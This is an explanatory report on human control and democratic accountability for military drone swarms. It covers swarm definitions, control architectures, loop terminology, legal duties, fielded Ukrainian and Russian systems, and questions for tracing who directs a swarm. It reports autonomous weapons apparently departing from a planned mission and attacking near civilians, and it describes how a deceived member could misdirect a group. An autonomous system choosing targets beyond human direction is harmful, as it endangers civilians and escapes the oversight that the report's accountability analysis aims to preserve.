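# Human control and democratic accountability for military autonomous swarms

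## What a military swarm is and what controlling one means

A military swarm is a group of machines that adjust their actions to one another as they carry out a shared task, without a person steering each one. Its members can be aircraft, boats, ground vehicles or a mixture, and they may carry weapons, cameras or cargo. Most swarms now in military use consist of a few small drones. Armed forces want swarms partly because one operator can use several machines at once, and partly because a swarm can keep working after losing some members.

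The same arrangement makes swarms hard to oversee. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) since 2014. *Swarm Robotics* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020), a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), reports that the chair of a 2016 CCW expert meeting recorded doubts about how people could keep "meaningful human control" over swarms. The term means having enough understanding of, and influence over, each use of force to be responsible for it. The study's vocabulary is still useful, but its account of existing systems is dated.

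### What makes a group a swarm

States have not agreed on a definition of a military swarm. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli proposed a working definition of a swarm as several robots that coordinate to reach a shared goal. They recognised that definitions cause trouble in a forum that may ban whatever it defines, so they also described swarms by their features: mass, diversity, collaborative behaviour, communication between members, and autonomy with decentralisation.

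Experts disagree on how many machines make a swarm. Some accept two, while others require at least 40. A large swarm suits searching a wide area or saturating air defences, but it is easier to spot, and its members are more likely to collide or lose contact. A swarm's members may be identical, or they may carry different sensors and weapons and do different jobs.

Collaboration is the main feature that distinguishes a swarm from other groups of drones. At the 2018 Winter Olympics, Intel flew 1,218 drones in a light show, then a world record. An external computer commanded every drone, and the drones made no decisions of their own. Some light shows include a little collision avoidance, so their drones have a limited awareness of each other, but they still follow scripted choreography. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli classify such behaviour as collective but not collaborative.

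A small team with a shared plan is more like a swarm. In a basketball team, each player knows the play and their own part in it, and can guess what the others will do next. Some specialists reserve the word "teaming" for robots that work this way, and say that a swarm's group behaviour grows out of simple interactions between members. Others find the distinction confusing, and the terms are used inconsistently. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli use a hunting wolf pack to illustrate teaming, while Verbruggen (2019), in *The Question of Swarms Control*, lists a wolf pack among natural swarms. Someone reviewing a weapon can leave the label open and ask what happens when the plan fails. The coordination came from the plan if each machine carries on with its assigned part, but at least some of it comes from the group if the others take over the missing part.

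Members of a swarm need information about each other to coordinate, but they do not need radio. Fish in a school keep together by watching their neighbours, and robots can do the same with cameras. This matters in war because an enemy can jam or spoof radio links. A group of drones may also be coordinated even if it sends no radio signals.

War on the Rocks' *Between a Roomba and a Terminator* defines autonomy as the ability of a machine to perform a task without human input. The definition covers tasks as different as holding altitude and choosing a target, which is one reason the narrower term "autonomous weapon" remains in dispute, as Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. In a typical swarm, each member runs its own copy of the software and reacts to local conditions. Birds do this with nobody in charge, but Ekelhof and Persi Paoli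 stress that a robot swarm ultimately works at the direction of people.

Journalists and officials often use the word "swarm" for any large drone attack. *Drone Swarms* (2026), a commentary published by the Ukrainian defence news site Militarnyi, calls a hundred drones launched together along pre-programmed routes a salvo. They come much closer to a swarm if they exchange information, redistribute targets after losses and change their behaviour as a group. Drones that follow synchronised plans without communicating fall between the two, and they can look just like a swarm from the ground. Verbruggen calls simultaneous attacks without internal coordination "proto-swarms". Film of many drones arriving together is therefore weak evidence of swarming, so an investigator needs to know how the software works.

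### Command, control and coordination

Ekelhof and Persi Paoli divide steering a swarm into three activities. Command is the orders that people give to the swarm. Control is the distribution of those orders and tasks within the swarm, which depends on a design they call the control architecture. Coordination is how members carry out the tasks together, for instance by following a leader or by voting. Once a mission is under way, only command needs a person. People shape control and coordination mostly beforehand, when they choose and set up the software.

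Officers and engineers use "command" and "control" differently. In NATO usage, command is the authority vested in an individual to direct, coordinate and control forces. Control is a commander's authority over part of the activities of subordinate organisations, and it brings responsibility for seeing that orders are carried out. It includes watching the result and reporting back, so that the commander can decide again. An engineer who reports that control of the swarm works may mean only that the algorithms share out tasks correctly, but an officer may take this to mean that somebody can follow the swarm and correct it. Both can be true of one system, but algorithms can share out tasks correctly even when nobody can follow or correct the swarm.

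The gap shows most clearly at the lowest level of command. Armies commonly distinguish strategic command, which turns political aims into military objectives, from operational command, which plans a campaign around them, and tactical command, which directs particular forces in action. The decision to deploy a swarm may come from either of the upper levels, but the swarm operates at the tactical one. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli suggest that, once launched, a swarm could be said to exercise tactical control over its own elements, because it directs local movements as a junior commander otherwise would. That is a fair description of the swarm's work but not of its authority, because military control comes with responsibility, which software cannot bear.

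To Vima's *AI Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield*, a Wall Street Journal report from September 2025, describes a common Ukrainian operation against a Russian trench with one reconnaissance drone and two drones carrying small bombs. An operator exercises command by setting a target zone and giving the order to engage when the drones spot an enemy position. Control and coordination happen on the drones, where the reconnaissance drone maps the route for the bombers and software determines which of them releases its bombs, and when. The mission takes three people, a planner, a drone operator and a navigator. Without the software it would take nine, according to the Ukrainian officer who described it.

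### In, on and out of the loop

Debates about autonomous weapons use three terms for a person's role in an attack. A person is "in the loop" when the machine cannot attack until they approve. A person is "on the loop" when the machine can attack by itself, but they are watching and can stop it. People are "out of the loop" when nobody can intervene after the machine is switched on and before it attacks.

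United States policy uses a different test. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy covers a weapon that can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", as quoted in *Defining Autonomy*, a June 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. A weapon with a human on the loop can therefore count as autonomous, because it doesn't need anyone to intervene even though someone could.

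The loop terms apply to a single function, and one machine has many. A drone may navigate with nobody in the loop and still wait for permission to strike. In a swarm, that permission may cover one object, everything of a certain kind, or a whole area. In the trench mission, if the operator gives the command to engage after seeing the position, a person is in the loop for the target, though not for the moment of release or the choice of drone. If the operator gives it beforehand, to take effect whenever the drones find something, the software both finds the target and strikes it. The officer's account fits either reading. Swarmer, the Ukrainian company behind the software, told the newspaper that a human ultimately makes the decision to pull the trigger. This suggests the first reading but doesn't establish when the human decides.

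*Defining Autonomy* shifts the focus from the drone to the software that fuses sensor reports, assigns targets and picks the weapon. It proposes treating that software as an autonomous weapon in its own right once it can select and engage targets without an operator. The proposal is especially persuasive for swarms, because if the drones only carry out assignments made elsewhere, examining them alone will not reveal who or what chose the target.

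### The legal duties and who bears them

International humanitarian law places three duties on anyone who attacks. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precaution requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify the target, to choose means and methods that spare civilians, and to cancel or suspend the attack if it proves unlawful. These duties fall on the parties to the conflict and on the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks, not on machines. *Whose Decision Was It?* (2026), an article from the Lieber Institute at the US Military Academy, states that they bind someone who employs a drone swarm exactly as they bind someone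 who orders an artillery strike. But a drone that has lost its link cannot receive an order to cancel, so a commander who expects jamming must decide before launch what the swarm may do if it loses contact.

### What "decentralised" leaves open

People call swarms decentralised, and the word runs together three matters that a commander or a legislator needs to keep apart.

Where does the computing happen? In decentralised execution, members work out their own actions from local information instead of waiting for a central controller.

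A swarm that computes everything on board can still be under central direction, meaning that one person or body sets the goals, limits or rules for all its members.

Democratic accountability requires the people who direct force to explain its use to elected representatives and the public, who can correct or remove them. A swarm's design cannot provide this accountability, however its processors are arranged.

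Armies have long separated what human subordinates must achieve from how they achieve it. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli cite Indian doctrine, which combines centralised intent with decentralised execution, so headquarters sets the goal and subordinates on the spot decide how to reach it.

### What is in use in 2026

When Ekelhof and Persi Paoli wrote in 2020, drawing on research from late 2019, robotic swarms were not yet operational and the technology was brittle. In December 2019, Verbruggen put operational military swarms a few decades away. Militaries began using small swarms much sooner. In 2021 Israeli military officials told local media that they had used a swarm of small drones to locate, identify and attack militants in Gaza, though the army seems to have said little about swarming since. Ukrainian forces began using Swarmer's software in 2024, at first to lay mines and later to attack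 Russian soldiers, equipment and infrastructure. Analysts told the Wall Street Journal that this was the first known routine use of swarm technology in combat.

In the most famous mass drone attack of the war, Operation Spider's Web on 1 June 2025, Ukraine struck Russian airbases across several time zones with small drones that it had smuggled close to their targets in wooden containers. The Lieber Institute article puts the number of drones at roughly 100, and Militarnyi puts it at 117. Each drone reportedly had its own pilot. The coordination came from eighteen months of preparation, the choice of targets and the timing, so Militarnyi treats the operation as a strategic success without swarm autonomy. Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI* reports Ukraine's account that AI helped the drones find and strike their targets when they lost signal. This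 backup guidance makes each drone more autonomous but does not change how the group works, because no drone has to take account of any other.

Spider's Web had a pilot behind every drone. The "coordinated autonomy" now described in Ukraine changes that ratio of people to machines. In the version Fink and Westlake (2026) describe in *NATO Drones*, one operator supervises several drones that navigate, exchange information and divide tasks even under jamming. The operator no longer has to choose the drone, because software helps determine which one is best placed to continue, based on its location, payload and chances of survival. The operator still chooses the target, confirms it and makes the final decision to engage.

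Fink and Westlake develop these systems, so they have a commercial interest in showing both that the technology works and that people stay in charge of it. Their headline figure of more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024 counts missions that used Swarmer's software, and does not show how often several drones coordinated an attack. The Ukrainian officer's figures from 2025 are smaller but more informative. His unit had used the technology more than a hundred times, usually with three drones, and he knew of others who had used eight. Tests had reached 25 drones, and Swarmer was preparing one with more than 100. At one stage, the drones exchanged so much information that they overloaded their own network.

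The main reason for caution about the word "swarm" is scale. Bob Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, told the newspaper that many would consider a full swarm to be hundreds of drones moving together and reacting on their own, and that the Ukrainian operations fell short of this. Nearly a year later, in August 2026, Militarnyi still judged that neither side had fielded swarms at scale and that Ukrainian deployments remained tactical. Coordinated groups are also the exception in daily fighting. According to CSIS, each drone in a typical Ukrainian or Russian strike mission in mid-2026 still had its own pilot, and it took three to six people to get one first-person-view drone to a target.

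Some newer systems are borderline cases. On 6 November 2026, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence announced work to scale up a technology already delivering cargo at the front (*Multi-drone control*, 2026). An operator marks an area on a map, the system calculates routes for the whole group that avoid collisions, and the operator takes manual control only in the final minutes. The ministry says the technology doubled one battalion's deliveries within a month. One person handles many drones, but the ministry doesn't describe the drones adjusting to one another, so the system looks more like central planning than a swarm.

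A demonstration by the US company Auterion raises the same doubt about a group of armed drones. InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Ukrainian retelling of a Bloomberg article from August, describes an operator on a Maryland farm who picked five patches of pixels on a camera image of an old British tank and pressed one button. Five quadcopters carrying chalk instead of explosives then flew the last 200 metres by themselves, each locked onto its own patch. Most of what a legal reviewer would want to know about the choice of target was settled before the operator pressed the button.

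Russia attacks with hundreds of Shahed drones, but they generally follow assigned routes, and Militarnyi found no public evidence that they redistribute targets among themselves in flight. The manufacturer Kronshtadt has promoted a design in which one large drone would manage up to ten small ones, but CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, published in April 2026, found no verifiable sign that anyone had fielded it.

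The V2U, a Russian attack drone with an onboard AI computer, is the hard case. Observers have seen it fly in groups of six or seven. When air defences shoot one down, the others take evasive action and regroup. Examples that Ukraine recovered in October and November 2025 had no modem or other means of external communication, which would leave people no way to control them after launch. CSIS suggests that the drones might coordinate by using onboard cameras to recognise distinctive markings on their neighbours' wings, but it cannot confirm this. Its papers also differ on how autonomous the drone is. The April study concluded that Russia had likely fielded a fully autonomous system, while the June paper held that nobody had yet fielded end-to-end onboard autonomy and that Russia had come closest.

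In May 2025, seven V2U drones reportedly left a planned mission after detecting a concentration of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. CSIS interprets this as the drones selecting targets and making decisions as a group. But the V2Us that Ukraine intercepted that June and July still carried mobile-network modems, so an operator may have had a link to the group in May. The drones' behaviour alone doesn't show whether anyone used it.

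## Tracing who directs a swarm that has no central controller

Better film of the V2U attack in May 2025 would not have settled whether a person directed the drones. In *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms*, Vega and Nowzari (2025) show why with six objects that move round a circle, evenly spaced and at the same speed. They could be parts of one rigid wheel, or loose objects that an outside force carries round. They could be robots that follow a single rule, turning one way when they see another robot ahead and the other way when they don't. In the right conditions, that rule produces a circle without any instruction to form one. Or they could be robots running software written to keep them circling a chosen point. A complete record of their positions fits all four explanations, because the differences lie in the sensors, memory and software.

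An investigator therefore has to start from the swarm's design and trace a person's order from where it enters the swarm to the resulting action.

### Where an order enters

Ekelhof and Persi Paoli distinguish four control architectures. In centralised control, the operator sends a command to one robot, which assigns a task to every other member. The members coordinate only through this controller, much as pilots coordinate through air traffic control. Losing the controller, unlike losing any other member, can cripple the swarm. Designers can provide for a successor, such as the surviving robot with the lowest tail number or the one flying highest, as long as that robot can do the job. An investigator then needs a record of any handover, because the robot that received the order at launch may not be the one that assigned tasks during the attack.

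Hierarchical control puts several "squad leaders" between the operator and the other members, sometimes in more than one layer. If one leader is lost, its squad may be left without instructions, but the other squads can carry on. All orders, including orders to stop, must pass through the leaders and take longer to arrive as the group grows, so the design suits small groups best. Verbruggen notes that many swarm engineers do not regard either of these centralised designs as a swarm, though policy discussions usually include them.

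In ensemble-level control, the operator broadcasts a command to the whole swarm, and each member works out how to carry it out. Losing one member does not stop the rest, but it may be impossible to predict what particular members will do.

Behavioural control also needs no lead robot. Every member carries a library of programmed behaviours, and the operator selects one. A swarm told to search might switch to tracking an object it finds, or even to targeting it. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli compare the library to an army's standing operating procedures. The swarm's behaviour is easier to predict than under ensemble-level control because designers wrote it beforehand, but the library is of little help in situations they did not foresee. Designers direct the swarm by writing the library, and the operator directs it by choosing from the library. The US Naval Postgraduate School has worked on such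 "playbooks", and Verbruggen warns that they reflect the designers' intentions rather than the operators'.

Only ensemble-level and behavioural control literally lack a central controller, meaning a machine between the human and the swarm's members. In both, a human command can still reach every member.

Ekelhof and Persi Paoli rank swarm architectures on several attributes, including resilience, predictability and the operator's influence during a mission, and find that none does best on all of them. Centralised control is more predictable but easier to disable. Architectures without a lead robot survive losses better, but they depend less on human input once the mission has begun, so an operator generally has less influence over it. The rankings are their own relative judgements, which assume that everything else stays equal, and do not measure any fielded system.

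### How members settle who does what

After a swarm receives an order, its members still have to coordinate. In the leader-follower method, one robot leads and the others hold their positions relative to it or take tasks from it. A person might name the locations and targets of interest, while the lead robot plans a route for each member. If the leader is destroyed, the followers lose their point of reference unless the designers have provided a replacement.

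In consensus methods, the members exchange messages until they agree, by voting or by auction. In an auction, members bid for a task set by a human order, and the winner might be the drone that is closest and carries the right payload. If some members are lost, the rest can vote or bid again, though the result may differ. The formula that scores the bids or counts the votes determines much of what the swarm does. Verbruggen mentions that engineers can also adjust the "personality" of members to influence how they vote.

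Swarm members that cannot exchange messages may coordinate by reacting to what their neighbours do, like musicians in a jazz ensemble. This emergent coordination can survive the loss of any one member, and it leaves an investigator no messages to examine.

Verbruggen treats consensus and emergent coordination as types of decentralised swarm, whereas Ekelhof and Persi Paoli treat them as methods that could in theory go with any of the four architectures. The UNIDIR scheme is more useful for tracing, because one swarm can mix methods. It may, for example, share data by consensus but follow a leader along its route. Knowing that a swarm is "consensus-based" is therefore of little use without knowing what its members reach consensus about.

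### One directed member can steer the rest

A swarm whose drones follow only local rules can still have a single source of direction. For example, three drones, A, B and C, fly in a line, and each can observe only the drones next to it. An operator fixes A's heading at 90 degrees. B and C start at 0, and at each step each one changes its heading to the average of its own and its neighbours' headings. At the first step B moves to (90 + 0 + 0) ÷ 3 = 30. C stays at 0 because it can observe only B, which was still at 0.

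| Step | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 90 | 30 | 0 |
| 2 | 90 | 40 | 15 |
| 3 | 90 | 48.3 | 27.5 |
| 4 | 90 | 55.3 | 37.9 |
| 5 | 90 | 61.1 | 46.6 |

From then on, the gap between each follower's heading and 90 degrees shrinks by a sixth at every step, and C comes within one degree at step 26. The operator who fixed A's heading has determined where all three will go, even though B and C never receive an order and C never observes A.

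The outcome changes if A starts at 90 but then averages like the others. All three drones settle at about 25.7 degrees, a heading nobody chose. It is a weighted average of their starting headings, in which B counts for more because it has two neighbours. *Discrete-Time Consensus Networks* (2021) explains that fixing one member's value turns a leaderless network into one with a leader, which in other settings is called a "stubborn agent". A drone with a jammed compass would steer the group just as well as one under orders, so tracing who directed the swarm requires finding both the drone that steered it and the reason its heading was fixed.

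In *Coordination of Groups of Mobile Autonomous Agents Using Nearest Neighbor Rules* (2003), Jadbabaie, Lin and Morse proved that this kind of steering works in much larger groups whose members keep changing neighbours. In their model, every member moves at the same speed and averages its heading with those of all members within a set distance. Without a leader, the headings converge on a common value that depends on how the members started and which members were near each other as they moved. If a leader holds a fixed heading, all the others converge on it, provided that chains of neighbours link them to the leader often enough. The followers treat the leader like any other neighbour.

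*Human-on-the-Loop Distributed Control of Grid-Interactive Buildings for Demand Response Participation* (2026) applies the same principle to buildings, which match a leader using only information from their neighbours. The followers have no access to the leader's input, and only those directly linked to the leader receive its output. If a swarm worked this way, a recovered follower's log could be complete and still contain no record of the person who set the leader's course.

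A few members can steer a group without the others knowing that there is a leader. *Effective leadership and decision-making in animal groups on the move* (Couzin, Krause and colleagues, 2005) simulated animals that kept a minimum distance from their neighbours and otherwise moved towards them and lined up with them. A few of the animals also had a preferred direction, such as the way to food, which they balanced against staying with the group. None could tell which of the others were informed. Larger groups needed a smaller share of informed animals to travel with the same accuracy. The paper cites honeybee swarms, in which about 5% of the bees can guide the rest to a new nest. *Leadership in Moving Human Groups* (Boos, Pritz and colleagues, 2014) tested people with a computer game in which players could see only the movements of adjacent players, and found that an informed minority could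 lead an uninformed majority to the minority's goal.

Couzin and colleagues also simulated groups in which two sets of informed animals preferred different directions. The group travelled between the two directions if they were close. If they were far apart, the group took one of them, at random when the sets were equal in size and usually the majority's when one set had even a single extra member. Giving the informed animals a stronger attachment to their own direction could make the group more accurate, but also more likely to break up. If two headquarters each directed a few members of a swarm built on such rules, the swarm might take a course that neither had ordered. An enemy who deceived a few members might also redirect the rest. However, these simulations model how groups travel, which is different from choosing a target.

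### How separate readings become one attack

Before a group can attack, it needs a composition rule, which determines how the readings or choices of individual members become one group action. Burak Oktenli describes three such rules in a July 2026 Lieber Institute article on drone swarms and accountability.

Under the first model, a small group engages only when every member's own targeting threshold is met. Oktenli places small Ukrainian drone teams from early in the war close to this model, and considers it fairly easy to trace because people's confirmations are explicit and recorded. Under the second, a large operation is designed to succeed if enough drones reach their targets, even when many others are lost. Responsibility then spreads across the whole group, since the conduct of one drone does not establish whether the operation was lawful. Under the third, a lead element coordinates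 and the rest follow. The decision is easy to locate, but anyone who deceives the lead element also misdirects every follower. Oktenli's example is Russian long-range strike packages, but it fits only loosely because there is little evidence that Shahed drones coordinate in flight.

The Ukrainian teams' attacks were traceable because people confirmed the targets. Requiring every member to agree is not enough by itself, because five drones could satisfy that rule if the software on each crossed a threshold, and there would be no human confirmation to find. The rule that counts successful arrivals defines when an operation has worked, but it doesn't establish who or what identified each target.

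Oktenli's main point is that when engineers and commanders choose the composition rule, long before the swarm flies, they settle where a human decision will occur, if one occurs at all. When a court later has to assign responsibility, a commander cannot point to a decision that the design never required. Some swarms will offer modes with different rules, and for these the record should name the officer who selected the mode as well as the engineers who wrote it.

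The composition rule also affects how often the group makes a mistake. Suppose five drones observe an ambulance, and each has a 0.1 probability of mistaking it for a military vehicle. The table gives the probability that the group wrongly attacks under three ways of deciding. The voting figures are an illustration and are not Oktenli's, because Oktenli's rule concerns whether enough members reach their targets, not how they vote.

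| How the group decides | Errors are independent | All errors share one cause |
|---|---|---|
| All five must agree | 0.00001 | 0.1 |
| At least three must agree | 0.0086 | 0.1 |
| One leader decides | 0.1 | 0.1 |

If the drones' errors are independent, unanimity fails only when all five are wrong at once, which has a probability of 0.1⁵, or 0.00001. The majority figure is the probability that exactly three, four or five drones are wrong, which is 0.0081 + 0.00045 + 0.00001, or about 0.0086. A single leader is wrong as often as any one drone, with a probability of 0.1.

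Unanimity looks by far the safest rule, but if each drone also fails to recognise a real target one time in ten, a group that needs all five to agree will pass up about 41% of real targets. A commander under pressure may well prefer to require only a majority.

If the errors share one cause, the vote gives no protection. All five drones are right or wrong together, so the group errs with probability 0.1 under every voting rule. Shared causes are likely in a swarm whose members run copies of the same software. For example, an unfamiliar paint scheme could fool every copy. Oktenli adds that an enemy could slowly corrupt the swarm's shared picture of the battlefield. The swarm's records would remain orderly and consistent with one another even though that picture was false.

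Even a rare shared fault outweighs the benefit of voting. If something misleads all five drones in one case out of a hundred, they will be unanimously wrong about once in a hundred cases, roughly a thousand times as often as if their errors were independent. A log showing that all five agreed is therefore weak evidence of five separate checks. A weapons reviewer should ask how often each drone was wrong in testing and how often the drones made the same mistake about the same object.

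### Five questions for tracing direction

To find out who directs a swarm, a reviewer needs to ask five questions, which apply to any of the architectures. The reviewer should ask them separately about each important function, above all the choice of target, and record a name or office and a date with each answer.

1. **Who writes the objective?** Somebody has to define what the swarm is trying to achieve. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli cite a NATO publication on giving a swarm a "utility function", a formula that scores possible actions by their costs and rewards. Their example is a swarm that looks out for fast attack boats and relates every action to keeping damage to a ship as low as possible. Whoever writes such a formula also decides whether harm to a nearby fishing boat counts as a cost. Even a simple order to look for "red things" depends on someone having programmed what a red thing is.

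2. **Who sets the boundaries?** These include the area, the duration, and the kinds of object that the swarm may attack. Verbruggen compares two American air defence systems. For each new mission of the naval Aegis system, commanders write a doctrine that limits how it may operate. Operators of the land-based Patriot choose among programmed modes on a display. One view that she reports is that Aegis captures the commander's intent, while Patriot embodies that of its designers and testers. A reviewer can make the same distinction for a swarm by finding out which limits the unit can change and which arrive from the manufacturer.

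3. **Who holds the keys?** On Aegis, a person must insert a physical key before a missile can be fired. In a swarm, the equivalent is likely to be the digital credentials that make members accept an order as genuine. The person who issues or withdraws those credentials decides who can command the swarm, and may be far from the unit that flies it. The list should include any access that a manufacturer keeps for maintenance.

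4. **Who issues updates?** A new software version can alter a recognition threshold or a library of behaviours without any order passing down the chain of command. According to Verbruggen, programmers usually arrive at the group behaviour they want through long experiment, making small changes to the algorithms and observing the result. A small later change can therefore have effects on the group that earlier tests did not cover. The reviewer needs to know which version flew, who approved it, and what tests followed the last change.

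5. **Who can stop the group?** An organisation chart is poor evidence here. The person whom it names should give the order in a trial in which some members are out of contact, while the reviewer records how many of them comply and how long they take.

The answers will come mostly from documents and interviews, so the reviewer should check them against the machines' behavior, for example by changing a single input in a simulation or on a test range and observing how the group responds. In the line of three drones, changing A's fixed heading from 90 to 60 degrees eventually brings all three to 60. Starting B or C on a different heading affects only how long that takes. A's heading therefore directs the group, and the reviewer can ask who set it. If A instead averages like the others, no single drone directs the group, because changing one drone's starting heading by seven degrees shifts the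 final heading by two degrees for A or C and by three for B.

The five answers may point to different people. A ministry might write the objective while a company issues the updates and a battalion draws the search area. Humans direct the swarm throughout, but their direction is central only if one of these bodies can overrule the others or all of them answer to the same superior. Tracing direction to an office also does not establish whether the public has any say over it, which is a political matter.

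Ukraine has recovered V2U drones that had no modems. Even if nobody could have stopped them after launch, somebody had written their objective and loaded their last software version. Without a radio link, people can direct a drone only before launch, so an investigator should look for human direction in how it was prepared.

### Where central direction breaks down

One person can direct a swarm only if that person's choices reach its members. *Scale Fragilities in Localized Consensus Dynamics* (2022) states that a network with one fixed leader needs a path from the leader to each of the others. If B loses sight of A after the third step of the example, when B is heading 48.3 degrees and C 27.5, B and C can average only with each other. At the next step both turn to 37.9 degrees, and they stay there. If the link had failed before the first step, they would have stayed at 0. The operator ordered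 neither heading, and which one the drones took depended on when the link failed.

Swarm members that fall back on an instruction given before launch, such as to return or hold their position, are still under central direction. That direction is cruder, because the commander gave the instruction without knowing what the situation would be.

Late orders also cause problems. Members need time to respond and rearrange themselves, and the effect of a command depends on what the swarm is doing when it arrives. Verbruggen gives the example of a swarm that has partly broken up, where repeated orders to join together may scatter it further. An investigator who finds a correct order in the log knows what the operator intended, but still has to find out what state the swarm was in when the order arrived.

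A deeper difficulty is emergent behaviour, which is group behaviour that arises from interactions between members without being programmed into any of them. In 2020 Ekelhof and Persi Paoli found no general method for explaining how individual rules relate to group behaviour. Engineers can check that each member meets its specification, but Verbruggen points out that this does not verify the group. Mathematical models used to prove properties of the whole swarm often fail in practice, because members act at slightly different times, have some randomness built in, and lack information about the whole group. Some researchers doubt that an operator could reliably abort the mission of an emergent swarm that had begun to act dangerously.

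Some experts consider emergent behaviour unpredictable by nature, while others think people can predict its simpler forms. The averaging rule supports the second view, since Jadbabaie and colleagues proved what it leads to. But their proof covers only the heading and leaves out the random noise in the model they started from. No comparable proof exists for a swarm that searches, identifies objects and assigns weapons under jamming.

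Research since then has narrowed the gap but not closed it. *A Unified Stochastic Mechanism Underlying Collective Behavior* (Yin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) studies wood ants and proposes a single statistical principle for ant colonies, physical systems and robot swarms, which the team used to make robots cooperate. *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) still calls understanding and regulating the step from local rules to group behaviour "a central challenge". It notes that hand-written rules usually work for only one task, and that behaviour learned in training may fail in new conditions.

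Jin and colleagues' own method, PhySwarm, treats a swarm rather like a fluid. Its equations describe how the density of robots changes as they move towards a goal, spread out, and switch between jobs. A neural network adjusts the strength of each effect within set limits, and the method converts the result into a velocity for each robot. This lets engineers translate between the group's pattern and its members' motion. Jin and colleagues tested the method on foraging, changing formation, and search and rescue, in simulation and with small laboratory robots. They present these as proof-of-concept missions, and none involved an enemy trying to disrupt the swarm.

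One body can therefore write every rule a swarm follows and still be unable to foresee what the swarm will do. The claim that the swarm is centrally directed would then be true of the rules but unproven for the results. A weapons reviewer can reasonably accept that claim for the behaviours, group sizes and communication failures that testers have tried, but should want new tests when any of these changes. Group size matters more than it may seem to. When Swarmer's drones overloaded their own network, the fault lay in the traffic of the whole group, and an engineer examining one drone alone would probably have missed it.

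## Giving orders to a swarm

Any order to a swarm makes some decisions and leaves others to the machines. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli describe five kinds of order: low-level instructions, a commander's intent, the choice of a stored behaviour, approval of a plan that the machines propose, and limits on area and time. Commanders can combine them, for instance by marking out an area, telling the swarm to search it and requiring their own approval for each attack. A reviewer then has to find out which of those orders covered the choice of target.

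### Low-level instructions

A low-level instruction specifies what the swarm should do and usually where, such as photographing a location or patrolling a perimeter. The operator chooses the task and the sequence of steps, and the machines work out their routes, their spacing and which of them does what. Such orders already worked in tests and simulations in 2020. They suit narrow tasks whose terms engineers can define and test in advance. They fail when a definition matches the wrong object, or when the reason for an order no longer applies. A swarm ordered to form a protective ring around a truck will keep protecting it after the enemy captures it, unless somebody has programmed a condition for stopping.

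An operator who points at a target doesn't have to define it. In Auterion's demonstration on the Maryland farm, the operator marked five points on the tank and pressed the button, and the drones flew the last 200 metres on their own. According to InternetUA, they would have followed the tank if it had moved. The operator had decided what to attack, where to hit it and when to begin, so the drones only had to track their points and steer towards them.

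The operator's judgement can still go out of date while the drones are in flight. A real crew might climb out to surrender, and InternetUA describes no further check after the operator presses the button. At an assumed speed of 20 metres a second, drones would cover 200 metres in ten seconds. They would need 100 seconds to cover two kilometres, which leaves much more time for the situation to change.

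Public accounts of a test can leave even the form of the order unclear. On 8 January 2026, a lead drone and three attack drones running Auterion's software hit three mock tanks in Florida. This was the first experiment in Swarm Forge, a Pentagon programme to develop drone swarms that find and destroy targets, and one of the defence secretary's "pace-setting" projects (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon preparing for drone swarm ‘crucible’*, 2026). The narrator of the Pentagon's video said the lead drone would identify what to hit. But Auterion told Breaking Defense that a single human operator had designated the targets (*DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’*, 2026).

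The narrator's account implies that the operator told the drones to find something to attack, while Auterion's implies that the operator pointed them to specific targets. Both could be right if the lead drone found candidates and the operator chose among them. Auterion (2026) announced the result as one operator commanding three drones against three targets, which fits any of these versions.

### A commander's intent

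A commander can also specify the result and leave the method to the swarm. *Commanding the Swarm* (Scharre, 2015) gives the example of telling a swarm to find enemy targets and letting it work out how. Such orders are useful when a battle changes too fast for a detailed plan, or when the swarm may lose contact with headquarters. But they make the swarm's behavior harder to predict, as ensemble-level control does.

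In 2020 it was unreasonable to expect robots to carry out an order such as "take that hill". Software now handles plain language far better, but somebody still has to turn the order into something a machine can measure. *A Framework for Safely Scaling Multi-Agent Teams*, an article from the Australian Army's research centre, points out that people's goals are largely qualitative, while a machine optimises quantities. "Secure the perimeter" might become a rule that no stretch of fence goes unobserved for more than 30 seconds. A swarm could satisfy that rule perfectly while somebody climbed over the fence in full view, because the rule doesn't require the swarm to respond to what it sees.

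Scharre's example of human soldiers shows how much a commander's intent can leave unsaid. The airdrop over Normandy on D-Day scattered the paratroopers and wrecked the Allies' detailed plans, but the Germans found the small, dispersed groups very hard to counter. Scharre suggests that simple guidance can work in such conditions, such as "run to the sounds of gunfire and shoot anyone not dressed like you". Taken literally, that order covers every civilian in Normandy. Trained soldiers would know the exceptions without being told, but a swarm would apply only those programmed into it.

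Commanders can give a swarm an intent and also fix part of how it is carried out. In an Australian Army project that combines swarms with human teams for reconnaissance, people decide the sequence of movements, the means of communication and the surveillance priorities. The machines may vary the sequence as conditions change, but only as far as their functions allow. Scharre also imagines controllers who mark a map with artificial "pheromones" that attract the swarm to targets and repel it from threats. Marking the map would be quick, but a controller who makes one target more attractive may not foresee how the swarm will balance its response to that target against the others.

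### Choosing a stored behaviour

Under behavioural control, the operator chooses only which stored behaviour the swarm runs and when, and the swarm's members handle movement, obstacles and communication. This suits routine, repeatedly tested tasks and requires very little data exchange between the operator and the swarm.

Even when the library includes a behaviour that fits the situation, the operator may misunderstand what it does, because a label such as "track" doesn't specify how close the drones will come or what they will do if the object splits into two groups. Operators who change behaviours during a mission need to know what each one looks like in practice, and their choice has to reach the swarm in time.

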